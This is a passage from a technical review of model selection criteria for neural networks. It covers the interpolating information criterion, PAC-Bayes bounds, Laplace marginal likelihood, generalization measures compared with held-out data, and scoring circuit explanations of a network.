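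### A linear example with two labels

For linear regression with an $n\times d$ feature matrix $X$ and $R=\frac12\|w\|^2$, the criterion becomes

$$\mathrm{IIC}=2\log\|X^{+}y\|+\frac1n\log\det(XX^{\top})-\log n,$$

where $X^{+}y$ is the minimum-norm exact fit. No approximation is involved in this case. Apart from a constant, the IIC is the exact free energy at the best prior width, times $2/n$.

The table compares three ways of using three features to describe two examples with labels $y=(1,2)$. In each row, the IIC is the sum of the prior and sharpness terms minus $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

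| Features of the two examples | Minimum-norm fit | Prior term | Sharpness term | IIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 1.61 | 0 | 0.92 |
| (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1) | (1, 2, 0) | 1.61 | 0.90 | 1.81 |

AIC and BIC rank the three models equally here, because all three have three parameters and no training error. In the first model, the third feature helps fit the label 2, which shortens the coefficient vector enough to outweigh the extra sharpness. In the third model, the extra feature is uncorrelated with the labels and gets a coefficient of zero, but it still worsens the score because it makes other labels more probable and the observed labels less probable. The first model's marginal likelihood is about 1.18 times the second's, which is weak evidence, as expected from two observations.

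Multiplying all the features by $c$ divides the coefficients by $c$. The prior term falls by $2\log c$ and the sharpness term rises by the same amount, so the IIC stays the same. MacKay's count of effective parameters would change, because its prior width is fixed in advance. The IIC still depends on the features' relative scale, though: multiplying only the third feature of the first model by 10 raises its score from 0.75 to 1.65.

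### Experiments with random features

Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the linear formula on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They replaced each image with random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of random combinations of the pixels, so that they could choose any number of features. They averaged the results over 100 random samples of 1,000 images each. The combined curve, with BIC below the threshold and the IIC above it, had the same double descent shape as the test error.

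The curve has that shape only if we leave out the critical region near $d=n$, where the peak is. The experiment also doesn't show that the IIC can compare a small model that fits imperfectly with a large one that fits exactly, because it uses a different criterion on each side of that region. Above the threshold, both the score and the error fall as size increases, so ranking the models from largest to smallest would give much the same order.

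*A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) extends the linear criterion to penalties of the form $\sum_j|w_j|^p$. It splits the criterion into a regularization term, which depends on the size of the coefficients, and a sharpness term, which contains the rest. With $p=2$, adding a feature can only shorten the minimum-norm solution and raise the determinant, so the two terms move in opposite directions. Hu and Hodgkinson propose this trade-off as a replacement for the classical bias-variance trade-off.

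When $p=1$, however, the penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and its corners rule out a Laplace approximation, so the paper calculates the volume near the solution directly. In its experiments with $p=1$, both terms fell as features were added.

For $p=1$, 2 and 3, the rank correlation between the IIC and squared error on new data, across different numbers of random features, was between 0.78 and 0.85 on a data set of facial temperatures and above 0.93 on the other seven data sets. In most cases it was at least 0.99.

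These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because only the number of features varied within each comparison. With $p=2$, the regularization term alone had a rank correlation of −1.000 with the number of features on every data set. A rule of preferring more features might have done as well as the IIC. A second experiment, with polynomial features on the temperature data, is more informative because error did not keep falling as the model grew, and the IIC followed the error. However, this result is shown only as curves for one data set, without a correlation.

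The published formula for $p>2$ also contains an error. It should use the penalty's curvature along the set of exact fits, but it uses the product of the curvatures in all $d$ directions. For a single example with features $(1,1)$, label 1 and $p=3$, the factor should be 1/2 and the formula gives 1/4. Because of this error, multiplying all features by 10 lowers the $p=3$ score by 2.3, when it should have no effect. The $p=3$ correlations therefore need recalculating. Even a corrected version would stop working at $d=3n$, because beyond that point no prior width minimizes the free energy.

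### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the expected loss on new data of parameters drawn at random from some distribution $\rho$, such as a posterior. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[L_n]+\frac1n\left[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\varphi)+\log\frac1\delta+D\right],$$

where $D$ depends on how much the training loss varies between samples under the prior. A posterior that stays close to the prior and still fits the data gets a good guarantee.

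Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, applied this to the posterior in the limit of zero noise. For a model with $m$ outputs and squared error as the loss, their bound is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]\le m\,(1+\log2\pi+\mathrm{IIC})+P+\frac2n\log\frac1\delta,$$

plus terms that vanish in the limit. $P$ depends on the variability of the loss at $w_0$, before any fitting. If it is the same for two models, the one with the lower IIC has the lower bound.

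The bound cannot be right as stated. Dividing all the labels by 1,000, as when converting meters to kilometers, lowers the IIC by 13.8 and can make the right side negative, but squared error is never negative. The problem comes from the KL term, which is infinite when $d>N$ because the posterior is confined to the exact fits, and these have zero probability under the prior. The proof substitutes a formula for the free energy in which the infinite part has canceled.

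Keeping a small amount of noise makes the bound valid but loose. For a model with one output, each tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds about 2.3 to the KL part of the bound on squared error. By comparison, always predicting zero has an error of 1 if the labels have a mean square of 1. Hu and Hodgkinson use a version that divides the free energy by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. This version leaves out the same infinite part, but with an IIC of 0.75 and 1,000 examples it still allows an error of about 57. The bound gets looser with more data because the free energy grows roughly in proportion to $n$. Neither paper evaluates its bound on a data set. PAC-Bayes theory gives a reason to expect some link between free energy and test error, but no usable guarantee for a model chosen by the IIC.

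### What a deep network would have to satisfy

The derivation requires an exact fit, which a classifier trained on log loss (cross-entropy) never reaches with finite weights. Hodgkinson and colleagues exclude this loss and suggest a squared-error score for classification. This allows an exact fit if the network's raw outputs are trained to equal 0 or 1, but not if a softmax layer turns them into probabilities, which reach 0 and 1 only in the limit of infinite raw outputs.

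The matrix $G$ must have full rank. If two training images are identical, $G$ has two identical sets of rows, so the determinant is zero and the sharpness term is minus infinity for every network.

The IIC also requires a single best exact fit, which the symmetries of neural networks rule out under ordinary priors. Swapping hidden units produces separate copies of a fit, but counting all the copies for a layer of 1,000 different units would lower the IIC by only 0.02 with 500,000 labels. Continuous symmetries matter more. A transformer's attention heads multiply pairs of matrices, and rotating one matrix while reversing the rotation in the other changes neither the output nor the squared length of the weights. The best exact fits then form a continuous family, so $\kappa$ is zero and the IIC is minus infinity.

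The regularizer $R$ must account for everything that determines which exact fit training finds, including the optimizer and the initial weights. This is simple for linear regression, where gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution. Nobody has a comparable formula for deep networks in general, and Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues leave it to future research. We also can't choose $R$ after training to match the weights we found. With $R(w)=\|w-w^*\|^2$, any trained network becomes the best exact fit, but $R(w^*)-R(w_0)$ is then zero and the score is again minus infinity.

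Computation is a further obstacle, since $GG^{\top}$ has a row and a column for every label. In *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) calculated its determinant for ResNet50, an image classifier, on 50,000 images in ten classes. The 500,000 by 500,000 matrix took up nearly a terabyte, and the direct calculation took 8.8 days. Extrapolating from 5,000 images took 1.5 hours and came within 0.02% of the direct result. For ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes, storing the matrix would take 13.1 exabytes.

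The 0.02% figure measures agreement with a calculation in 32-bit arithmetic, which was inaccurate in smaller tests. For ResNet9 and ResNet18 on 1,000 images each, 32-bit arithmetic gave errors of about 0.28 and 0.34 in the IIC's sharpness term, while extrapolation from 500 images gave errors of 0.10 and 0.19. The true values for the two networks differed by 1.5, so either method would have ordered them correctly on this term. For MobileNet on 2,500 digit images, however, the extrapolation was off by 1.9.

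No one appears to have published an IIC value for a deep network. Ameli and colleagues write that their method "opens the door" to routine use of the IIC, but they report determinants, not IIC values. Computing the IIC would also require the curvature term, which needs the determinant of a matrix with $d-N$ rows, or tens of millions for ResNet50. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) uses related mathematics to model how the eigenvalues of such matrices are distributed in trained networks, which is a different task from ranking the networks.

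### Whether language models interpolate

Large language models generally don't fit their pretraining data exactly. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that training and held-out loss stay nearly identical during pretraining, even when model size grows by a factor of 500 and compute by a factor of 250,000. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) explains that when each example is used only once, every training step uses new data, so training in effect minimizes the expected loss directly.

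Language models also seem to have too little capacity to fit their training data exactly. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which leaves about 0.18 bits of storage per token. Reproducing ordinary text exactly takes well over one bit per token, even when a good model helps predict it.

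Repeating a small data set many times can push a language model toward memorizing it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model for 100 passes over one-fortieth of the recommended amount of data. Held-out loss was lowest after 16 passes and then rose for the rest of training. The IIC would not apply to this model either, because it was trained on log loss.

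## Whether these scores predict which network does better on new data

Most of the evidence on deep networks concerns the marginal likelihood and measures of sharpness and weight size. These scores rank networks almost perfectly in some comparisons and backwards in others. A modest amount of held-out data usually gives a more reliable ranking. The scores can still help when labeled data are scarce, or when a network has too many penalty settings to tune by trial and error.

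### The Laplace approximation for deep networks

BIC drops the terms of the Laplace approximation that depend on the prior and the curvature. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, keep them. With a Gaussian prior of precision $\alpha$ centered on zero, their approximation is

$$\log p(\text{data})\approx -nL_n(\hat w)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\hat w\|^2-\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(1+\frac{\lambda_i}{\alpha}\right),$$

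where $\hat w$ is the trained network and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the total training loss. A direction without curvature adds nothing to the last term, so the score stays finite where the Laplace approximation without a prior is infinite. The method still treats the loss as quadratic, however, so it makes the same error as MacKay's count on a loss like $w^4$.

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Immer and colleagues replace it with cheaper matrices, each of which discards something:

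- **Gauss-Newton** drops the part of the Hessian that depends on the second derivatives of the network's outputs.
- **Empirical Fisher** uses only the gradient of each example's loss, which divides the cost by about the number of classes. If a regression network fits every label exactly, these gradients are zero and so is the estimated curvature.
- **Kronecker-factored** versions ignore all interactions between layers and approximate each layer's block by a product of two small matrices.
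- **Diagonal** versions ignore all interactions between parameters.

The diagonal version can end up counting parameters, which the method was meant to avoid. Suppose a model predicts $(w_1+\dots+w_{10})x$ with noise variance 1, the squared inputs add up to 100, and $\alpha=1$. The data determine only the sum of the ten parameters. The full matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, 1,000, and gives a penalty of 3.5 nats. The diagonal matrix has ten entries of 100 and gives a penalty of 23 nats, because it treats each parameter as if the data determined it separately.

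The score also depends on $\alpha$, which Immer and colleagues tune during training. Every few epochs, they pause training the weights and adjust a separate precision for each layer by gradient ascent on the approximate marginal likelihood. With the Kronecker-factored version and an update every ten epochs, training takes about twice as long as usual. After training, they compare architectures by their final scores.

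They ranked about 40 networks per data set this way, using the diagonal empirical Fisher matrix. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the candidates were convolutional networks and ResNets with widths from 2 to 64 and depths from 1 to 110. The rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 0.97 on both. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it was 0.69. Immer and colleagues suggest that a much smaller network often scored higher there than a slightly more accurate one.

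The correlation of 0.97 is impressive for a score computed from training data alone, but the candidates differed widely in accuracy. Wider ResNets had both higher scores and higher accuracy, and ResNets beat plain convolutional networks on both, so a rule of thumb about width and architecture would also have ranked many pairs correctly. The score means little in absolute terms because it depends on which matrix is used. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, it was −0.97 nats per example with the Kronecker-factored matrix and −1.36 with the diagonal one. That difference of 0.39 is larger than the 0.25 gap between the same network and a ResNet when both are scored with the Kronecker-factored matrix.

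*Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the method's assumptions also interact poorly with stochastic training and normalization layers. The method assumes that the weights are at a peak of the posterior, but stochastic training may stop before reaching one. A normalization layer rescales its input to a standard size, so doubling the weights before it leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the curvature by four. Immer and colleagues avoided batch normalization, the most common kind, because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior.

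### A correlation that changes sign with the prior

Lotfi and colleagues used the same setup with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets of different depths and widths, again on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They first fixed the prior precision at 100, 0.1 or 0.001 instead of tuning it. They compared the Laplace marginal likelihood with the test accuracy of predictions averaged over the approximate posterior.

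At a precision of 100, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the precision fell, the rank correlation between the two became increasingly negative, so at 0.001, choosing the network with the highest marginal likelihood would have tended to select a less accurate one. Changing the precision had little effect on the accuracies.

The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose that a larger network fits 50,000 training examples better by 0.1 nats each, or 5,000 nats in total, but has 10,000 more directions with a curvature of 10. With a precision of $\alpha=100$, the penalty for each extra direction is 0.05 nats, or about 480 in total. With $\alpha=0.001$, it is 4.6 nats, or about 46,000 in total. Leaving aside the term for the size of the weights, the larger network scores better at $\alpha=100$ and far worse at $\alpha=0.001$, even if its predictions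 are the same at both.

Tuning the precision, as Immer and colleagues do, made the correlation positive again. But with a single precision for the whole network, the correlation was positive only across all the candidates together, and it was negative among the convolutional networks alone. A separate precision for each layer worked better. Lotfi and colleagues point out that there is no rule for deciding in advance how many prior settings to tune to get a positive correlation. The two papers therefore agree about the tuned score but disagree about whether its success justifies using marginal likelihood in general to choose between trained networks.

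### Good marginal likelihood, worse predictions

Part of the trouble comes from the Laplace approximation, but even an exact marginal likelihood can rank models in the wrong order for prediction. Lotfi and colleagues show this with models that estimate the mean of a Gaussian. For example, suppose that ten observations with variance 1 have an average of 0, which is also the true mean. Model A has a prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1,000. Model B has a narrow prior centered on the wrong value, 1.5, with a variance of 0.07. Model B has about three times the marginal likelihood, because model A spreads its prior over a huge range of values that don't fit the data. But once both models are updated on the data, model A has an excess loss of only 0.002 nats per new observation, while model B still estimates the mean as 0.88 and has an excess loss of 0.37.

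The same effect can favor a model that is too simple. Lotfi and colleagues generated data from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, then compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with three. The larger model predicted better once it had about 50 observations, but the marginal likelihood was higher for the smaller one until there were 297. Giving the higher frequencies a narrower prior, which matched how the data were generated, removed the conflict. So the earlier lag with *Dorian Gray* can be partly due to a poor prior. For a deep network, though, nobody knows which prior on the weights would remove the lag.

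Fong and Holmes prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to leave-$p$-out cross-validation averaged over every value of $p$ and every possible held-out set, if the score is the log probability of the held-out examples. With 50,000 examples, half of those values of $p$ involve predictions from fewer than 25,000. The average therefore includes how well the network predicts after training on very few examples, such as 12, which is of little use to someone who will train on all 50,000.

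The log marginal likelihood also differs from a measure of how well the posterior average predicts. An average of several networks that make different mistakes can predict much better than any one of them. Lotfi and colleagues show that the log marginal likelihood equals the average training log-likelihood of single draws from the posterior, minus the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior, and neither term rewards variety among the draws.

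The Laplace approximation adds its own error because it uses only one peak of the posterior. In a small example where the mean is $\sin(w)$ and the prior on $w$ is uniform, widening the prior includes more equally good peaks, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it still includes only one peak.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

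To reduce the influence of early predictions, Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping them. The conditional log marginal likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(X_i\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})=\log p(X_m,\dots,X_n\mid X_1,\dots,X_{m-1}).$$

To compute it, we fit a posterior to the first $m-1$ examples and draw parameter settings from that posterior. We then calculate the probability that each setting gives to all the remaining examples together, and average these probabilities. This is much easier than estimating the full marginal likelihood by sampling from the prior, because those samples almost never fit the data.

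Across the 25 architectures, the conditional score had a positive rank correlation with accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks didn't fit this trend. They were accurate but overconfident, giving the right answer very little probability when they were wrong. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic, brought these networks closer to the trend. Estimates from SGLD sampling gave similar results.

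In a further comparison of six well-known architectures on CIFAR-10, the ordinary marginal likelihood correlated positively with test log-likelihood when the data set was small and negatively when it was larger. The conditional score correlated positively at every size.

The conditional score fits a posterior to part of the data and scores it on the rest. It therefore loses the main advantage of the marginal likelihood, which is that every example can be used for training. The question is whether it predicts which network does better on new data more accurately than an ordinary validation loss on the same held-out examples.

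Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, explains that the validation loss scores each held-out example separately, while the conditional marginal likelihood scores them jointly, so the model can learn from each one before predicting the next. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely networks, which we score on 100 held-out examples. The table shows two cases with the same validation loss.

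| Probability given to the correct answers | Validation loss of the average prediction | Conditional score, as a loss per example |
|---|---|---|
| One network gives 0.9 every time, the other 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Each gives 0.9 on half the examples and 0.1 on the other half, on opposite halves | 0.69 | 1.20 |

In the first case, a few examples are enough to identify the good network, and the joint score includes the benefit of identifying it. If the posterior stays fixed after training, as it does in most applications, users don't get that benefit. They would see a loss of about 0.69 in both cases, which the validation loss measures and the joint score does not.

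Kirsch also describes when the conditional score can fail. With plenty of data, joint and individual scores converge, and models differ only in how closely they can match the true distribution. With less data, which Kirsch warns "can still be a lot", a model's prior may also conflict with the data. If the models with better priors match the true distribution less closely, a score that averages over part of the learning curve can lead to choosing the model that generalizes worse. Kirsch demonstrates this on a simple binary regression task. The longer review on the 2024 blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization"*, also questions how applicable and effective the conditional score is in deep learning.

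Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the difference between joint and individual scores, and their results weaken the case for the joint one. The validation loss of the posterior average also correlated positively with test accuracy, while that of the single trained network correlated negatively, which they attribute to overconfidence. This is a reason to average or recalibrate the predictions before comparing losses, or to measure accuracy directly on the held-out examples if accuracy is what matters.

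The choice of held-out measure matters because log-likelihood and squared error can disagree about which model is better, as *Are You Using Test Log-Likelihood Correctly?* (Deshpande et al., 2024) shows. For example, suppose the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecast centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 is overconfident but has the lower squared error. A forecast centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1 has the lower log loss, 1.5 compared with 5.3.

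### Forty measures on thousands of networks

Before these disputes about the marginal likelihood, two large studies tested many simpler measures of complexity. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied seven training and architecture settings, with three values each, giving $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Including repeats and a second data set of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each one when its training loss reached 0.01, because differences in training loss would otherwise have helped predict the result. They then compared 40 measures with the generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error.

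Their first statistic is Kendall's τ, the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. A high τ can be misleading, because a measure that detected only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 in their experiments. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results into a second statistic, Ψ. The depth-only measure would have a Ψ of 0.11.

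| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| True gap plus noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.438 | 0.256 |
| Path norm (a measure of weight size along paths through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from the layers' largest singular values | −0.537 | −0.434 |

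Networks with more parameters tended to have a smaller gap, so any penalty that grows with the parameter count would have tended to rank them in the wrong order. The best of these measures was a form of sharpness, based on how far one can move the weights in the worst direction before training error rises to 10%. Its τ corresponds to ordering about 74% of pairs correctly.

Jiang and colleagues included the noisy versions of the true gap to show how hard the task was, but these rows also let us compare the sharpness measure with held-out data. If a network's error rate is 20%, an estimate from 400 held-out images has a standard deviation of 0.02, and one from 64 images has a standard deviation of 0.05. Over all pairs, the sharpness measure did only slightly better than 64 images would have done. In the controlled comparisons behind Ψ, it did slightly better than 400 images would have done.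 Both samples are much smaller than the standard CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging, arguing that a theory that claims to explain generalization should not fail completely in some settings and make up for it in others. They tested 24 of these measures on pairs of networks that differed in learning rate, depth, width, training set size or data set. For each pair of settings, they trained ten networks per setting with different random seeds, made all 100 comparisons between the two groups, and discarded those in which the difference in error was within the noise. In total they evaluated 1.6 million rankings.

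Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one pair of settings. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but the effects of changing depth and width were much harder to predict. For width, filtering left only 328 of about 4,000 pairs of settings, because widening these networks barely changed their error.

Judging these measures by their worst case is harsh, since some were reliable in about 90% of the settings on the house-number data. But someone choosing between two particular networks can't tell whether their case is among the failures without held-out data, which would already show which network does better.

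### Tests since 2020

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, changed one training setting at a time while keeping the data and architecture fixed. For a ResNet-50 trained on FashionMNIST with SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not rise or fall steadily as the training set grew. Reducing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten raised it to between 100,000 and a million. Test error barely changed across these three settings. The path norm also continued to change after the networks had fitted every training example, rising with Adam and falling with SGD.

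One PAC-Bayes measure was more stable under these changes. But it gave nearly identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, on which the networks had very different error rates.

A bound based on the marginal likelihood did best in their tests. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, which they estimate by treating the network as a Gaussian process, its limit at infinite width. The bound ranked the three data sets correctly and followed the fall in error as the training set grew. Like any marginal likelihood, it is the same for every optimizer and learning rate, so it cannot rank two training runs of one architecture. The Gaussian process also leaves out the features that a network learns during training. The result therefore supports the marginal likelihood only as a measure of how well an architecture suits a data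 set.

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) also tests the Takeuchi criterion, a version of AIC that doesn't assume the model is correct. It compares the generalization gap with a ratio of two traces, an approximation of the criterion's penalty that takes less computation. On a reduced set of digit images, the rank correlations for four kinds of small network were −0.46, −0.63, −0.19 and 0.28, so in three of the four a larger penalty tended to accompany a smaller gap. The correlation was high only when the networks had many parameters per training example. The paper describes such networks as close to the neural tangent kernel regime, in which training changes the network so little that it behaves like a linear model.

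Training settings alone can also produce a positive correlation. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) examines measures based on the fractal dimension of the path that the weights follow in training. These measures correlate positively with the generalization gap, but in the classification experiments the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, also correlated strongly with the gap.

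No one appears to have tested LLC estimates as Jiang and colleagues tested other measures, by training many networks, changing one setting at a time and measuring held-out accuracy. The modular-addition experiments in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* don't provide such a test across widths, because networks of every width generalized. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the LLC ranked two models in the wrong order on a task of fitting sine waves. A wide ReLU network that had memorized the data had a smaller LLC than a linear model that generalized. The ReLU network had many redundant directions, whereas the linear model was regular.

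Even a perfect estimate of the LLC, λ, would not be enough to tell which of two networks predicts better. Predictions from one region have an expected loss of about $L+\lambda/n$, so with 50,000 training examples, a difference of 100 in λ changes the expected loss by only 0.002 nats per example. Differences in $L$, the expected loss of the region's best parameter, can be much larger, and they can't be seen in the training loss when both networks fit the training data exactly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes comparing the volumes themselves across networks that generalize better and worse. This would include the constant factor that λ leaves out, but it still wouldn't measure $L$.

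### Held-out data as the rival

Held-out data estimate $L$ directly, without any assumptions about the network. The held-out examples only need to be independent, come from the distribution of interest, and have played no part in training or selection. If a network is right on 90% of 10,000 such examples, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.3 percentage points.

Comparing two networks on the same examples is more precise, because most examples are easy for both networks or hard for both. Suppose that on 4% of 10,000 examples, one network is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then $\sqrt{0.04/10{,}000}$, or 0.2 percentage points. With about 6,400 examples, a true difference of half a percentage point would equal two standard errors.

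The table compares this with the other scores.

| Score | Computation for each candidate | Error bars | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss or accuracy | One pass over the held-out examples | Simple and reliable | Labeled examples kept out of training |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Five training runs | Approximate, because the runs share data | A training method cheap enough to repeat |
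| AIC, BIC | Almost none | None valid for singular models | A maximum-likelihood fit |
| WAIC, WBIC | Long sampling runs | Valid only if the sampler covers the posterior | A prior |
| sBIC | A search for the best fit | None for a single data set | λ for every pair of model and submodel |
| LLC | Hundreds to thousands of sampling steps | Spread across runs, which misses bias | Sampler settings, weights near a minimum |
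| IIC | The determinant of a matrix with a row per label | Numerical error only | An exact fit and a known regularizer |
| Laplace marginal likelihood | About twice normal training, with tuning | None for the approximation error | A well-tuned prior |
| Conditional marginal likelihood | A posterior fitted to part of the data | Spread across ways of splitting the data | A prior and held-out examples |
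| Sharpness | Repeated evaluation at shifted weights | None for error on new data | A scale for the shifts |

Laplace scores come without error bars, which is a bigger handicap than the computation they require. A difference of 0.02 nats per example between two scores may be real, or it may come from ignoring the interactions between layers, and the calculation gives no way to tell which. With held-out data, we know the size of the likely error and can reduce it by collecting more examples.

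Held-out data have drawbacks too. They leave fewer examples for training, and if we retrain on all the examples after choosing a network, the network we deploy is not the one we tested. Cross-validation uses all the examples, but it evaluates a training procedure rather than a single trained network. Comparing many networks on the same held-out set also tends to make the best one look better than it is. If 1,000 networks all have a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of them will appear to have an accuracy of about 91%. Testing only the winner on a second held-out set removes this bias.

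Cross-validation is also a poor way to identify the true model. Gronau and Wagenmakers criticized leave-one-out cross-validation for not favoring a simpler true model strongly enough. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a reply on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls this a known limitation of using the method in a way its developers don't recommend. AIC and WAIC have the same weakness because all three methods estimate predictive loss.

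### When a criterion is still worth computing

The marginal likelihood is most clearly useful for tuning many continuous settings at once. Immer and colleagues tuned up to about 400 prior precisions in a single ResNet. Trying every combination of three values for each would take more than $10^{190}$ training runs, but the Laplace formula has a derivative with respect to every prior precision, so one run can adjust them all. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network tuned this way reached 80.5% test accuracy, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation chose the prior precision. The less accurate diagonal version of the formula did worse than cross-validation for fully connected networks, for example 85.7% against 88.1% on FashionMNIST.

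Small data sets are another case, because a held-out set of 30 examples gives a very noisy ranking and takes away data that the network needs. On six of eight small regression problems, the networks that Immer and colleagues tuned by marginal likelihood matched or beat Bayesian networks tuned by cross-validation. On one of the other two, predicting the drag of yacht hulls, the Gauss-Newton version had a test loss of 5.9, against 1.0 for the best cross-validated method. The marginal likelihood alone would not have revealed this failure, which showed up in the average loss over ten random splits of the data.

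Lotfi and colleagues recommend the conditional version for small data sets. They used it to tune Gaussian processes that take their inputs from a neural network, and its advantage over the ordinary marginal likelihood was largest when there were few examples. But Kirsch's counterexample also involves little data, so a small data set isn't enough to make the conditional version safe.

Tuning more settings also makes it easier to overfit the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the prior mean of a Gaussian process, and trained the network to maximize the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. This can happen because the marginal likelihood penalizes only the parameters it averages over, not those we choose by maximizing it.

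Sometimes there are no suitable held-out data because the future task is unknown. When a pretrained network will be adapted to a later task, often with far less data, a checkpoint's accuracy on the pretraining data doesn't directly measure how well it will adapt. In *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, Munn and Wei propose a "downstream free energy" for choosing which checkpoint to adapt.

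The marginal likelihood also remains the natural score for inference between fixed hypotheses. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of Mercury's orbit. General relativity predicted the observed irregularity closely, while an undiscovered planet could have produced many different orbits, so relativity has the higher marginal likelihood even though both explanations fit. Because the score is higher for the more constrained explanation when both fit, it can also be used to find the number of dimensions in a data set, or to detect that rotating an image doesn't change its label.

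## Ranking explanations of what a network computes

We can score an explanation of a trained network much as we score a statistical model, by how well it predicts the network's behavior and how complicated it is. Data are easy to collect, because anyone with access to the network can run it again. But incompatible explanations often predict the recorded behavior equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. The choice then depends on how we measure complexity, or on a different kind of experiment.

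### The network as a source of data

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers queries about the network. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) A query can be an ordinary input, or an intervention that sets one of the network's internal activations to a chosen value. The analyst chooses a distribution of queries, a class of candidate explanations and a measure of error $D$. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

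$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[D\left(a(Q),\,a_e(Q)\right)\right],$$

where $a(Q)$ is the network's answer to query $Q$ and $a_e(Q)$ is the answer that $e$ predicts. This is the explanation's generalization loss, with the network as the source of the data.

For a circuit, $L(e)$ measures faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the network's outputs. A common choice of $D$ is the KL divergence between the two outputs. To run a circuit by itself, researchers ablate the rest of the network, which means replacing the signals outside the circuit with zeros, averages or signals from a different input. The complexity $C(e)$ is usually the number of connections in the circuit, called edges, or the length of a description. With $n$ queries, a natural score is

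$$nL(e)+C(e).$$

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 32,491 edges between its components. Suppose that each edge in a circuit adds a penalty of 5 nats. One circuit has 200 edges and a divergence of 0.01 nats per query, and another has 400 edges and a divergence of 0.005. The smaller circuit scores better up to 200,000 queries. The larger one then scores best until about 32 million queries. Beyond that, the whole network is the best explanation because its divergence from itself is zero.

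In ordinary model selection, the available data determines $n$, but here the analyst can choose it, and so decides how much an extra edge must reduce misfit to be worth including. Researchers who fix a maximum error or a circuit size in advance make the same tradeoff between misfit and size.

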